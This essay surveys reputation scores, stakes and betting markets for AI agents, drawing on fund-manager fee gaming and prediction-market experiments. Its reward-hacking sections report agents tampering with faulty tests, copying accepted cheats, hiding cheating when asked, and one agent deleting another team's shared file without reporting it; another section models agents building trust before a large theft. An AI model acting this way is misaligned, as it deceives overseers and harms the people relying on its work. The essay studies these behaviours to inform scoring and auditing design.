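*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that fund managers with no skill can copy a skilled manager's record by taking a small risk of ruin. The argument first appeared in their working paper *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007).

Suppose a skilled manager earns 10 per cent a year more than a safe investment. An unskilled manager with $100 million can try to match this by selling 110 million claims. Each claim pays $1 if some event with a probability of 1/11 happens, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. At a fair price the claims bring in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, just enough to pay every claim. The event probably won't happen (the chance is 10/11), and the manager then reports a 10 per cent gain. If it does happen, the buyers of the claims take the whole fund.

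Over five years, the skilled manager multiplies the fund by 1.1^5, or 1.61. The unskilled manager has a 1/1.61, or 62 per cent, chance of matching that record exactly. In general, the chance of matching a record that multiplies money by k is 1/k. Nobody who makes only fair bets can have a better chance, because of the same limit that applied to rivals of the Kelly bettor.

The table, from Foster and Young, gives the probability that an unskilled manager still has a perfect record.

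| Excess return copied | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

An investor would have to watch a manager earn an extra 10 per cent a year for 48 years to get this probability down to 1 per cent. More frequent reports would not help. An extra 10 per cent a year is about 0.026 per cent a day, which the manager can fake on 99.97 per cent of days, and the chance of lasting five years is still 62 per cent. Statistical tests based on how much returns vary would not help either, because the faked returns are the same every year until the collapse.

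The proof's main assumptions are that managers can place bets of any size at fair prices, that investors see only the returns, and that a manager's pay is never negative. An unskilled manager can then collect the skilled manager's fees with probability 1/k, so faking an extra 3 per cent a year for ten years earns at least 74 per cent of those fees on average. In another example, an invented manager called Oz, who has no skill, charges 2 per cent of his $100 million fund each year, plus 20 per cent of profits above a benchmark. His fees over five years average more than $19 million.

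Foster and Young note that con artists and unskilled managers who sincerely believe they can beat the market both have reason to take such risks, and that investors lose in either case.

### Why changing the pay doesn't help

Delaying a manager's pay until the end still leaves a reason to fake returns. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund receives 20 per cent of any excess profit after ten years, and the benchmark doubles in that time. A manager who fakes an extra 3 per cent a year gets $13.8 million with probability 74 per cent and nothing otherwise. Clawbacks, which make managers repay earlier fees after a collapse, have the same weakness, because they leave a ruined manager no worse off than if the fund had never opened.

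Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't deter them much either. The bets are fair, so their own investment breaks even on average, and they still expect to profit from the fees.

Penalties can make a manager's pay negative, which the earlier premise ruled out. Suppose the manager must put $10 million in escrow for five years and loses it if the fund collapses. An unskilled manager who copies the 10 per cent record has a 62 per cent chance of earning the fee and a 38 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so the scheme is profitable if the fee is above $6.1 million. But a skilled manager could have made $6.1 million by investing the deposit privately, and so would also refuse a smaller fee. Any penalty that keeps out risk-neutral unskilled managers therefore keeps out skilled ones too.

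Investors can tell the two funds apart if they can see the bets. The funds report the same returns, but from the first day one of them owes $110 million if a particular event happens. An investor who knows this can judge the risk without waiting for the event. *Gaming Performance Fees* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, and that delayed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. The working paper is more cautious about disclosure as a remedy, because it is very hard to design a measure of risk that managers can't get around with derivatives.

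### Rare failures among AI agents

An AI agent can take the same kind of risk without trading anything. Suppose 100 careful agents back up a client's data before every task and earn 1 credit per task. Another 100 agents skip the backup, finish sooner and earn 1.1 credits, but each agent has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the data on each task. The operator removes any agent that destroys data.

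A careless agent's chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. About 37 of the careless agents therefore finish with perfect records and 110 credits each, more than the 100 credits each careful agent has. If the operator averages ratings with the Beta rule described earlier, the surviving agents of both types score 0.99.

A perfect record is still some evidence of care. If an agent is equally likely at the start to be careful or careless, and a careless agent fails 1 per cent of its tasks, 100 clean tasks lower the probability that it is careless from 50 to 27 per cent. But the chance that a careless agent has a perfect record doesn't fall below 5 per cent until it has done 299 tasks. For an agent that fails one task in 10,000, that takes about 30,000 tasks, or more than four years at 20 tasks a day. Few models stay in use that long.

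Penalties should work better here than in finance. A skilled fund manager who leaves money in escrow gives up the large profit they could have made by investing it, but an agent's skill at maintaining databases can't make its deposit grow. Suppose the operator holds back all pay until task 100, and an agent that fails loses both its pay and a deposit. A careless agent then earns its owner about 40 credits in pay on average, but has a 63 per cent chance of losing the deposit. A deposit of more than about 64 credits makes running a careless agent unprofitable, while the owner of a careful agent only loses the use of the money temporarily.

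Requiring a deposit works only if the operator discovers the failure before returning the deposit. A client may notice missing data immediately, but a leaked password can go unnoticed for years.

Seeing how the agent works is the equivalent of seeing a manager's positions. If a log records whether the agent made a backup, the operator gets 100 observations from 100 tasks, whereas those tasks produce about one failure on average. But the agent might get around this check, for instance by making backups that nobody can restore.

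### Cashing in a reputation

An agent can also behave well until it has earned enough trust to make one large theft worthwhile. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for AI agents that sell services. Each agent's reputation has a level, F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1. In the paper's numerical examples, the volume of business an agent attracts is

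v = √(F × M),

so a perfect score with almost no history behind it brings in little work.

In each round, the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of volume, minus the cost c of doing the work well, and good work gradually raises F. A thief takes a share θ of the volume that clients have entrusted to it, abandons its identity, pays a cost k to return under a new one, and starts again with a very low F and M. With β again as its discount factor, the agent stays honest if

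fv − c + βV(honest) ≥ θv − k + βV(new),

where V(honest) is the value of continuing with its current identity and V(new) is the value of starting again.

The condition is easiest to apply to a well-established agent, whose reputation barely changes from one round to the next. For such an agent, honest work is worth fv/(1 − β) in total. In the paper's baseline, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7, k is 0.05 and a newcomer's volume is 0.01. The table compares honest work with theft at these values, counting what the new identity is worth as part of the value of theft.

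| Volume | Honest work, β = 0.9 | Theft, β = 0.9 | Honest work, β = 0.95 | Theft, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

The more patient agent is honest at every volume, but the less patient one is honest only until its volume exceeds about 0.45, after which it prefers to steal.

A better reputation increases both the future fees an agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal now. As volume grows, the future fees grow faster if f/(1 − β) exceeds θ. Otherwise, the amount it could steal grows faster. With these numbers, one theft is worth almost 12 rounds of fees. An owner who plans to shut an agent down sooner than that has little reason to protect its reputation, however good that reputation is.

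In a system that combines judgements, the equivalent of theft is misusing influence. An agent that wants a malicious patch approved may gain nothing from a weight of 40 per cent but succeed with 51 per cent. In the model, the value of theft rises in proportion to volume. A sudden jump in value would make it even more attractive to behave well first and cheat later, as the malicious agents did in the earlier example about the centre of a circle.

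### What a stake adds and costs

Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake equal to a share s of the agent's volume, which the system takes if the agent steals. The stake lowers the gain from theft to θ − s per unit. It also has a cost for honest agents, who can't use the money elsewhere. Let a be this cost per unit of stake in each round.

With β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, a stake of about 8 per cent of volume is enough to keep even the largest established agent honest. If the agent ignored the future, the stake would have to be about 61 per cent. Reputation therefore reduces the required stake by about 53 percentage points in this example, though it can't prevent theft alone.

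A larger stake can make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business. A thief loses each unit of stake once, but an agent that stays honest pays a cost of a per unit every round, which adds up to a/(1 − β). The temptation can grow with the stake if a is greater than 1 − β, because this total then exceeds the thief's loss. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never turns a well-established honest agent into a thief as long as a is smaller than the fee f. They leave open what happens when stakes cost so much that honest work is no longer profitable.

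Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. A good rating is valuable because it brings in more business. The cost of the stake makes that business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to make an effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on stakes would reduce the problem.

These calculations assume that the system always catches the thief. If it catches only one theft in ten, a thief who stakes 20 per cent of volume loses only 2 per cent of volume on average. The stake would have to be about seven times the volume to deter a theft of 70 per cent of volume without help from reputation.

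### Cheap pseudonyms

The model depends on what happens to an agent after it steals. An operator can ban an account, but if its owner can easily open another, the worst punishment available is to be treated as a newcomer. Gatta and colleagues build on Friedman and Resnick's point in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that reputation has less power over people who can easily replace their identities.

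In the baseline case, honesty depends strongly on giving newcomers little work. At β = 0.95, established agents never steal when a newcomer gets 1 per cent of the largest agent's volume. But if newcomers started with more than about 11 per cent, even the largest agent would do better by stealing, opening a new account and stealing again every round. The Beta rule gives an account with no ratings a generous score of 0.5, so if clients allocated work in proportion to scores, a thief's new account would get half as much work as a veteran with a perfect record.

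A low starting position also hurts honest newcomers. In the paper's examples, a newcomer that always does perfect work needs about 150 rounds to reach half the maximum volume if each round counts for 1 per cent of its record, and about 15 if each round counts for 10 per cent. But at 10 per cent, a thief can rebuild its reputation just as quickly.

Some systems let a thief keep its old account, where averaging makes one bad rating count for little against a long record. Gatta and colleagues show that theft becomes more attractive when more of the reputation survives, and in their simulations, forcing thieves to start again generally made theft worthwhile for fewer agents. Slow updates therefore make a new identity's reputation take longer to build, but they also reduce the reputation an agent loses from a single theft if it keeps its identity. An operator can avoid the second effect by wiping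 the record after proven misconduct instead of averaging the theft in.

### When cheating raises the score

In the models so far, misconduct lowers an agent's score if anyone notices it. But many systems score work with automated checks, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing what the client wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by breaking these rules.

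Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

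When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect differed between models.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

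Rejecting the cheats reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a cheat shows them working code. The working code would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

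Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled, and 82 per cent if the record showed that the system had accepted it. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled the work, a single planted cheater raised cheating to 30 per cent after a few rounds without warnings, and to 12 per cent with them.

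Cheating didn't always carry over to a second problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

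### How much models differ

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each model repeats every variant five times. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

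| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

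In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. If the operator had scored agents by how much space they freed, this one would have done very well.

A low cheating rate in one test doesn't guarantee good conduct in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in about one in 25 of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

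Asking agents whether they cheated isn't reliable either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### What a score based on accepted work selects

Suppose two agents are equally good programmers and each completes 100 tasks, five of which have a faulty test. The honest agent fails those five, while the other passes them by cheating. Under the Beta rule, the honest agent scores 0.94 and the cheating agent scores 0.99. If the system instead halves an agent's weight after every failure, the cheating agent ends up with 32 times the honest agent's weight. Under this halving rule, cheating agents that start with 10 per cent of all weight would have 78 per cent after five faulty tests and 99 per cent after ten.

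More data only moves more weight to the agents that cheat here, although it usually helps separate skill from luck. This is because the score measures what the system accepts, and cheating agents are better at getting their work accepted. If agents can see each other's accepted work, as in Vaid's teams, honest agents may start to copy the cheating ones. The weights could then become equal again because every agent is cheating.

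Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An operator that can't check everything could audit a sample and impose large penalties. Suppose an agent gains one point for accepted work and loses one for rejected work. If a faulty test rejects honest work but accepts a cheat, cheating earns two points more than honesty. If audits catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must be more than 20 points to make cheating a losing strategy. Even then, it won't deter anyone who can open a new account.

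Auditors also have to recognise cheating when they see it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at this. Even with Vaid's purpose-built detector, 22 per cent of the flags in the first experiment were wrong, although the detector was almost always right after revision.

Efroni's alternative is to plant opportunities to cheat and have a program detect when an agent takes them. Vaid's faulty tests can serve the same purpose, since honest work should never pass them. An operator could mix such tasks into an agent's ordinary work and keep a separate score for conduct, as long as the agent can't tell which tasks are planted.

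The number of planted tasks needed to catch an agent cheating depends on how often it cheats. If agents cheated on planted tasks at the rates Gray Swan measured, four tasks would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching Gemini 3.8 Flash at least once. It would take 72 tasks to have the same chance of catching Claude Opus 5.5, and about 370 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

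## How language models bet against each other

Few experiments directly test whether more accurate AI agents become wealthier. In the clearest one, agents with information of known quality bet against each other, and the best-informed agent won almost everything. When models bet on real events and have to judge their own accuracy, the size of their bets often affects their wealth more than how well they forecast.

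### Agents with signals of known quality

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, independent researcher Cheng Qian had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet in a shared pool. Qian published the predictions and the criteria for success before running the experiment. In each round, three coin tosses selected one of eight outcomes. The agents divided their money among the outcomes, and those that bet on the correct one shared the pool in proportion to their bets on it. An agent places the Kelly bet when it divides its money in proportion to the probability it gives each outcome.

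In the 40-round market mentioned earlier, three agents saw the same toss through different sensors. The first sensor was always right, the second was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the third 25 per cent. The prompts included these error rates. On average, the signals should move an agent's beliefs by 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 nats, respectively. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9 per cent of the money.

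Kelly betting would produce this result quickly. The best-informed agent gains 0.325 nats a round on the next best, so it should be 100 times richer than that agent after about 14 rounds. The two earlier forecasters, who reported 0.75 and 0.74, needed about 17,600 rounds to reach the same ratio.

But a perfect sensor also makes over-betting harmless, because an agent that bets everything on it never loses. If the best sensor had been wrong 5 per cent of the time, an agent that bet everything on it would have had a 13 per cent chance of lasting 40 rounds. In one run, the other two agents both ended at zero. They had probably each bet everything on one side, since a Kelly bettor with an unreliable sensor always keeps some money on the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the best-informed agent would still have won with an imperfect signal.

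In another part of the study, without live betting, Qian asked the model for its probabilities after each possible signal, averaged 12 answers, and calculated how fast agents would grow if they bet on those probabilities. In theory, the difference between two agents' growth rates should equal the difference in how much information they claim in their reports. The largest discrepancy was 0.046 nats, just under the 0.05 limit Qian had set in advance.

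This test is weaker than it sounds because almost all the predicted differences were zero. Within each of the four set-ups, every agent's signal was equally informative. The one exception came from an agent that reported too cautiously, claiming 1.301 nats of information while its two rivals each claimed 1.386. The predicted difference there was only 0.085 nats, and the discrepancy was more than half of that. The calculation mainly shows that Opus 4.8 can turn a clearly described signal into good probabilities, and what the agents did with money can be seen only in the live market.

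### Equal information, unequal wealth

In a second live market, two agents saw the same toss and a third saw a different one. The first two should have finished with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the five runs. In another run they finished with 75 and 25 per cent of the money, and in another with 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

Qian blames both chance and betting style. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the twins sometimes place different bets. If they bet everything, the one that is wrong can never bet again. But both twins still had money at the end of those two runs, which doesn't quite fit this explanation.

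The fifth run offers a better clue, because it broke down in a round in which nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred. An agent that knows one toss should divide its money equally among the four outcomes still possible, so it should always have some money on the right one. Every agent with money left must therefore have either misread its signal or bet nothing on an outcome that the signal allowed. Twins that placed Kelly bets would have made identical bets in every round, so luck decided which twin got richer only because their bets departed from the Kelly bet.

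These conditions made it easier for accurate agents to win, because all the agents ran on one model and their prompts stated exactly how reliable their information was.

### Turning forecasts into bets

An agent can lose money on favourable bets by staking too much, and overconfidence makes its Kelly bets too large. Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models to test different ways of betting on events on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet real money. The researchers simulated trades at the recorded prices and assumed the trades would not change those prices.

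One of their rules comes from the Brier score. An agent with forecast p buys 2(p − m) claims at price m, or bets against the event if p is lower than m. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, its profit is

2(p − m)(y − m) = [(m − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − m)².

The part in square brackets is the agent's advantage over the market in squared error. The last term is the squared difference between the agent's forecast and the market price. An agent that is more accurate than the price therefore makes money on average, but a less accurate one can too. If the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, an agent that forecasts 0.9 makes an average profit of 0.08, while one that correctly forecasts 0.6 makes only 0.02. Both earn an average of 20 per cent on what they stake, but the exaggerating agent stakes four times as much, so a system that set weights by total profit would favour it.

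The table covers five of the stronger forecasters, including two versions of GPT-5.5 with different prompts. The Kelly returns are derived from the differences Gu and colleagues report between rules.

| Model | Advantage over the market in Brier score | Return with the Brier rule | Return with Kelly bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +39% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29% | −100% |
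| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +27% | about +1,250% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −0.0056 | +7% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +17% | −100% |

Under the Brier rule, the better forecasters mostly earned more, although both versions of GPT-5.5 made money despite being less accurate than the market. With Kelly bets, four of the five forecasters lost everything. The fifth, which ranked only third in accuracy, multiplied its money by more than 13. The uncertainty range for that result runs from near-total loss to an enormous gain, so the ranking under Kelly betting is weak evidence of skill.

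### The same forecasts with different stakes

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the forecasts fixed to isolate the effect of betting rules. They replayed decisions that their trading system, Raven-Agent, had made on Polymarket. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent. Staking in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5 per cent, because the forecaster was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market.

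Raven-Agent's own rule first rejects trades with stale data, low confidence, too few other traders or too much money already staked on the same event. The remaining trades lost 4.7 per cent with $10 stakes, but gained 15.9 per cent with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly bet.

The forecasts behind that gain were poor. Their average Brier score was 0.329, and even the trades that passed the filters scored 0.258, both worse than the 0.25 that always reporting 0.5 would have scored. An operator that weighted forecasters by profit could therefore give a high weight to a bad forecaster with a good staking rule. The gain may not last, since it comes from only 42 trades and the researchers were testing their own system.

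Proportional staking did very badly here, although a very similar rule worked for Gu and colleagues. Their best models were more accurate than the market, whereas this forecaster probably wasn't.

Training an agent to be right more often can also lower its profits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper, *The Losing Winner*, in which training improved an agent's accuracy but worsened its returns, although a fixed rule placed the trades. The most accurate version lost 14.8 per cent. The paper measured accuracy as the share of correct calls, which ignores price. An agent that buys claims at 0.95 can be right 90 per cent of the time and still lose about 5 per cent on average.

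### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six leading models of early 2026 an account with $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. The models traded against the exchange's other users, and none could put more than 15 per cent of its account into one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0 to 30.8 per cent.

After 34 days, accuracy and wealth seemed to go together. Grok 4.20 had lost the least, 4.4 per cent, and had won 51.9 per cent of its settled bets, compared with 15.4 per cent for the last-placed model. But it had also taken large risks. It was up 15.5 per cent at one point and finished down 20.0 per cent. GLM-4.7, whose account fell least from its peak, overtook it and finished first.

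Zhang and colleagues think a model's success depends most on how accurate its first trade in each market is. But their results from four weeks on Polymarket show that when every agent is losing, an agent can also move up the ranking by risking less.

| Model | Trades | Settled bets that won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | none settled | 0.00% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5% | −0.09% |
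| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5% | −0.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 71.4% | −1.85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3% | −2.68% |

Grok 4.1 Fast came first without making any trades, though it had come last on Kalshi, where it did trade. The share of winning bets is also a poor guide to skill because it ignores prices. Claims that cost 0.10 should win only about one time in ten.

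Results on another benchmark, PolyBench, were similar. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, most models lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they were confident.

At least one language model has made money in live trading. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi using their Brier rule, and after 26 days it had $360.67, a return of 80 per cent. The return falls to 24 per cent without the three best and three worst trades, which suggests that a few large wins produced most of the profit.

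### Whether prices combine what agents know

An operator that only wants a good combined forecast cares less about traders' profits than about whether the price combines what different agents know. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested this with teams of three models that took turns trading a claim. Three yes-or-no facts determined whether the claim paid out, and each trader knew only some of them. An automated market maker took the other side of every trade. Under its pricing formula, a trader maximises its expected profit on each trade by moving the price to match its own belief.

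In the easiest version, each trader knew one fact, and the claim paid if at least two of the three facts were "yes". In the medium and hard versions, all three had to be "yes". In theory, rational traders should bring the price to the correct value in every version. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of it. The first column covers the four most capable of twelve teams from January 2026, and the second covers teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from April.

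| Version | January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, each trader knew two of the three facts, and the claim paid only if exactly two were "yes". All three were "yes", so the claim was worthless, but each trader saw only two "yes" facts and couldn't tell whether the third was also "yes". The first trader should therefore set the price at 0.5. The others can infer from that price that the first trader did not see two "no" facts, which would have shown that the claim was worthless. The second trader still can't tell whether the claim will pay and leaves the price at 0.5.

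The third trader can now work out the answer. If the fact hidden from it were "no", the second trader would have seen one "yes" and one "no". From the first trader's price, the second trader would have concluded that the remaining fact was "yes" and raised the price to 1. The second trader didn't do this, so all three facts must be "yes", and the third trader should cut the price to zero.

On the very hard markets, more capable models made fewer confident mistakes but did not find the answer more often. The share of these markets that ended at almost exactly the wrong price fell from 30.3 per cent across all the January teams to 10.4 per cent for the April teams, while the share that ended close to 0.5 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 per cent.

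A model can have difficulty combining information even when it sees all of it. When Qian showed Opus 4.8 three separate tosses, each through a sensor that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, its reports captured only 0.638 of the 1.104 nats available.

More capable models earned more in Galanis's January markets, where each trader started with £1,000. A trader earned about £14 more for each extra point it scored on an index of general capability, and about £11 less for each extra point in the group's average score. Credit earned against weak opponents is therefore not comparable with credit earned against strong ones.

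Trading order mattered too. The third trader gained about £20 on average, while the second lost about £100. The £120 gap is roughly what a trader would gain from 11 or 12 more capability points, about the difference between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The size of the gap is uncertain, but an operator that always calls on agents in the same order could easily mistake the effect of an agent's position for skill.

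### Who takes part

Agents that stay out of a market don't affect its price, so risk attitude can affect the combined forecast before anyone wins or loses. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had groups of ten GPT-5.2 agents trade claims on an event with a true probability of 5 or 95 per cent. Each agent saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, so all had equally good information. They could also put their money into safe or risky investments outside the market.

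Prompts gave half the agents a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. Pilot runs also included cautious agents, but Maresca left them out of the main experiment because they rarely traded and put most or all of their money into the outside investments. In the pilot markets, a cautious agent's information would have had almost no effect on the price, even though it was as good as any other agent's.

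Among the remaining agents, the bold half usually put over 80 per cent of their wealth into the market and the others about 65 per cent, so the bold half supplied about 55 per cent of the money. The agents held 75 per cent of their wealth in the market when the event was four days away, but only 17 per cent when it was two years away and the market paid no interest. They held less because the outside investments would earn returns in the meantime. Paying interest on their bets raised the two-year figure to 62 per cent.

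The price became only slightly less accurate. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points for the event four days away, 2.8 for the distant event without interest and 2.1 with interest. The agents who stayed had the same kind of information as those whose money left, so the market lost little information. The price could become much less accurate if cautious agents knew something the others didn't, such as a rare way for a patch to fail. Collecting probabilities instead of bets, as suggested earlier, would keep the cautious agents' information.

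Maresca's results show that an owner can change how boldly an agent bets by editing its prompt. They don't show what risk attitude a model has without such instructions, and none of these trading experiments measured it. Betting records are a poor substitute for measuring it, since a large stake can come from boldness, overconfidence or a mistake, as in the football-betting experiment.

A researcher could remove the uncertainty about a model's beliefs by offering it the earlier even-money bet and stating that the bet wins 60 per cent of the time. The researcher could then calculate the model's risk aversion γ from the fraction of its credit it stakes. The researcher would also have to vary the wording and the model's balance, because γ describes a stable risk attitude only if the fraction stays the same. If the fraction changes with the wording, a system that adjusts weights by results will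 be selecting among prompts as well as models.

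## Reputation and stake schemes in use for AI agents

Most operators use ratings, rankings or deposits to decide how much weight to give each AI agent, and few use betting markets. Whether a rating, ranking or deposit scheme favours accurate agents depends on what raises an agent's weight, who decides how much of it is at risk, whether losses are as large as gains, how long the agent's record is, and whether an agent can start again under another name.

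### Scores from a judge

In schemes for teams of language models, agents usually don't choose a stake. The operator's update rule sets how much each result counts, and another model determines what the result was.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Each agent's score then becomes

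old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

This is equivalent to an even-money bet in which the agent stakes a fraction of its score equal to η × its contribution. If η is 0.1, no agent can stake more than 10 per cent of its score, which is less than the Kelly bet for any team that is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Over-betting is therefore unlikely to be a problem.

A bigger worry is that the rule rewards influence. Suppose a team is right on 28 of 40 questions. The score of an agent credited with 40 per cent of every answer rises from 0.5 to 0.92, while that of an agent credited with 10 per cent rises only to 0.59. The second agent may have been right more often, but the others gave its answers little weight.

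The paper's two worked examples follow a slightly different rule, in which an agent's score rises or falls depending on whether it contributed more or less than the team's average. In one example, the correct answer was B and the team answered C. One agent had argued for C throughout, but the judge rated its contribution as average, so it kept its score, the highest in the team.

The experiments used teams of five small models, and in the main tests three of the five had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Showing the scores to the model that wrote the final answer raised accuracy in nearly every comparison, mostly by 5 to 20 percentage points. A plain majority vote did better on school mathematics, which Ebrahimi and colleagues think happened because the judge made too many mistakes when dividing credit for long calculations. The hostile agents also occasionally switched to the right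 answer during the discussion, which may have made voting safer than it would be against determined attackers.

With one to four hostile agents, a coordinator using scores stayed close to 31 per cent accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test, where guessing among four options would get 25 per cent. Without scores, the same coordinator never got above 24 per cent.

Results depended heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini as judge with a 3-billion-parameter model cut one team's accuracy on school mathematics by 54 per cent. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. The team with credibility scores solved at most 16 per cent of those problems, though a single model had solved 32 per cent before any exchange with the others. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task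 itself.

### Agents that rate each other

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, replace the judge with the agents themselves. DRF stands for Dynamic Reputation Filtering. Each agent proposes a solution, the others rate it, and the ratings of agents with higher reputations count for more. If the weighted rating w, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold, the agent's reputation r rises to

r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r).

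Otherwise it falls to

r − 0.1 × w × r.

For an agent with a reputation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, a rating of 0.9 raises its reputation to 0.545, and a rating of 0.5 lowers it to 0.475. A rating of zero leaves it at 0.5, so the worst possible work carries no penalty. The paper's text describes a larger penalty for worse work, so the formula is probably a misprint.

An agent that always gets 0.9 needs 18 rounds to raise its reputation from 0.5 to 0.9. According to the paper, the system then trusts the agent and exempts it from further reputation checks. The published pseudocode still updates the agent's reputation after each task, so the exemption may apply only when the system picks its team. If the exemption is full, an agent could earn permanent trust with 18 good rounds in order to exploit it later.

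Reputation gives good raters little protection against a group of bad ones. A rater's influence is proportional to e^r, where r is the rater's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The most trusted rater therefore has at most about 2.7 times the influence of the least trusted, so three accounts with zero reputation can outweigh one with a perfect score.

The system picks its team by a score that combines reputation, cost and a bonus for agents it has seldom tried. The bonus is

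√(2 ln(all selections so far)/this agent's selections).

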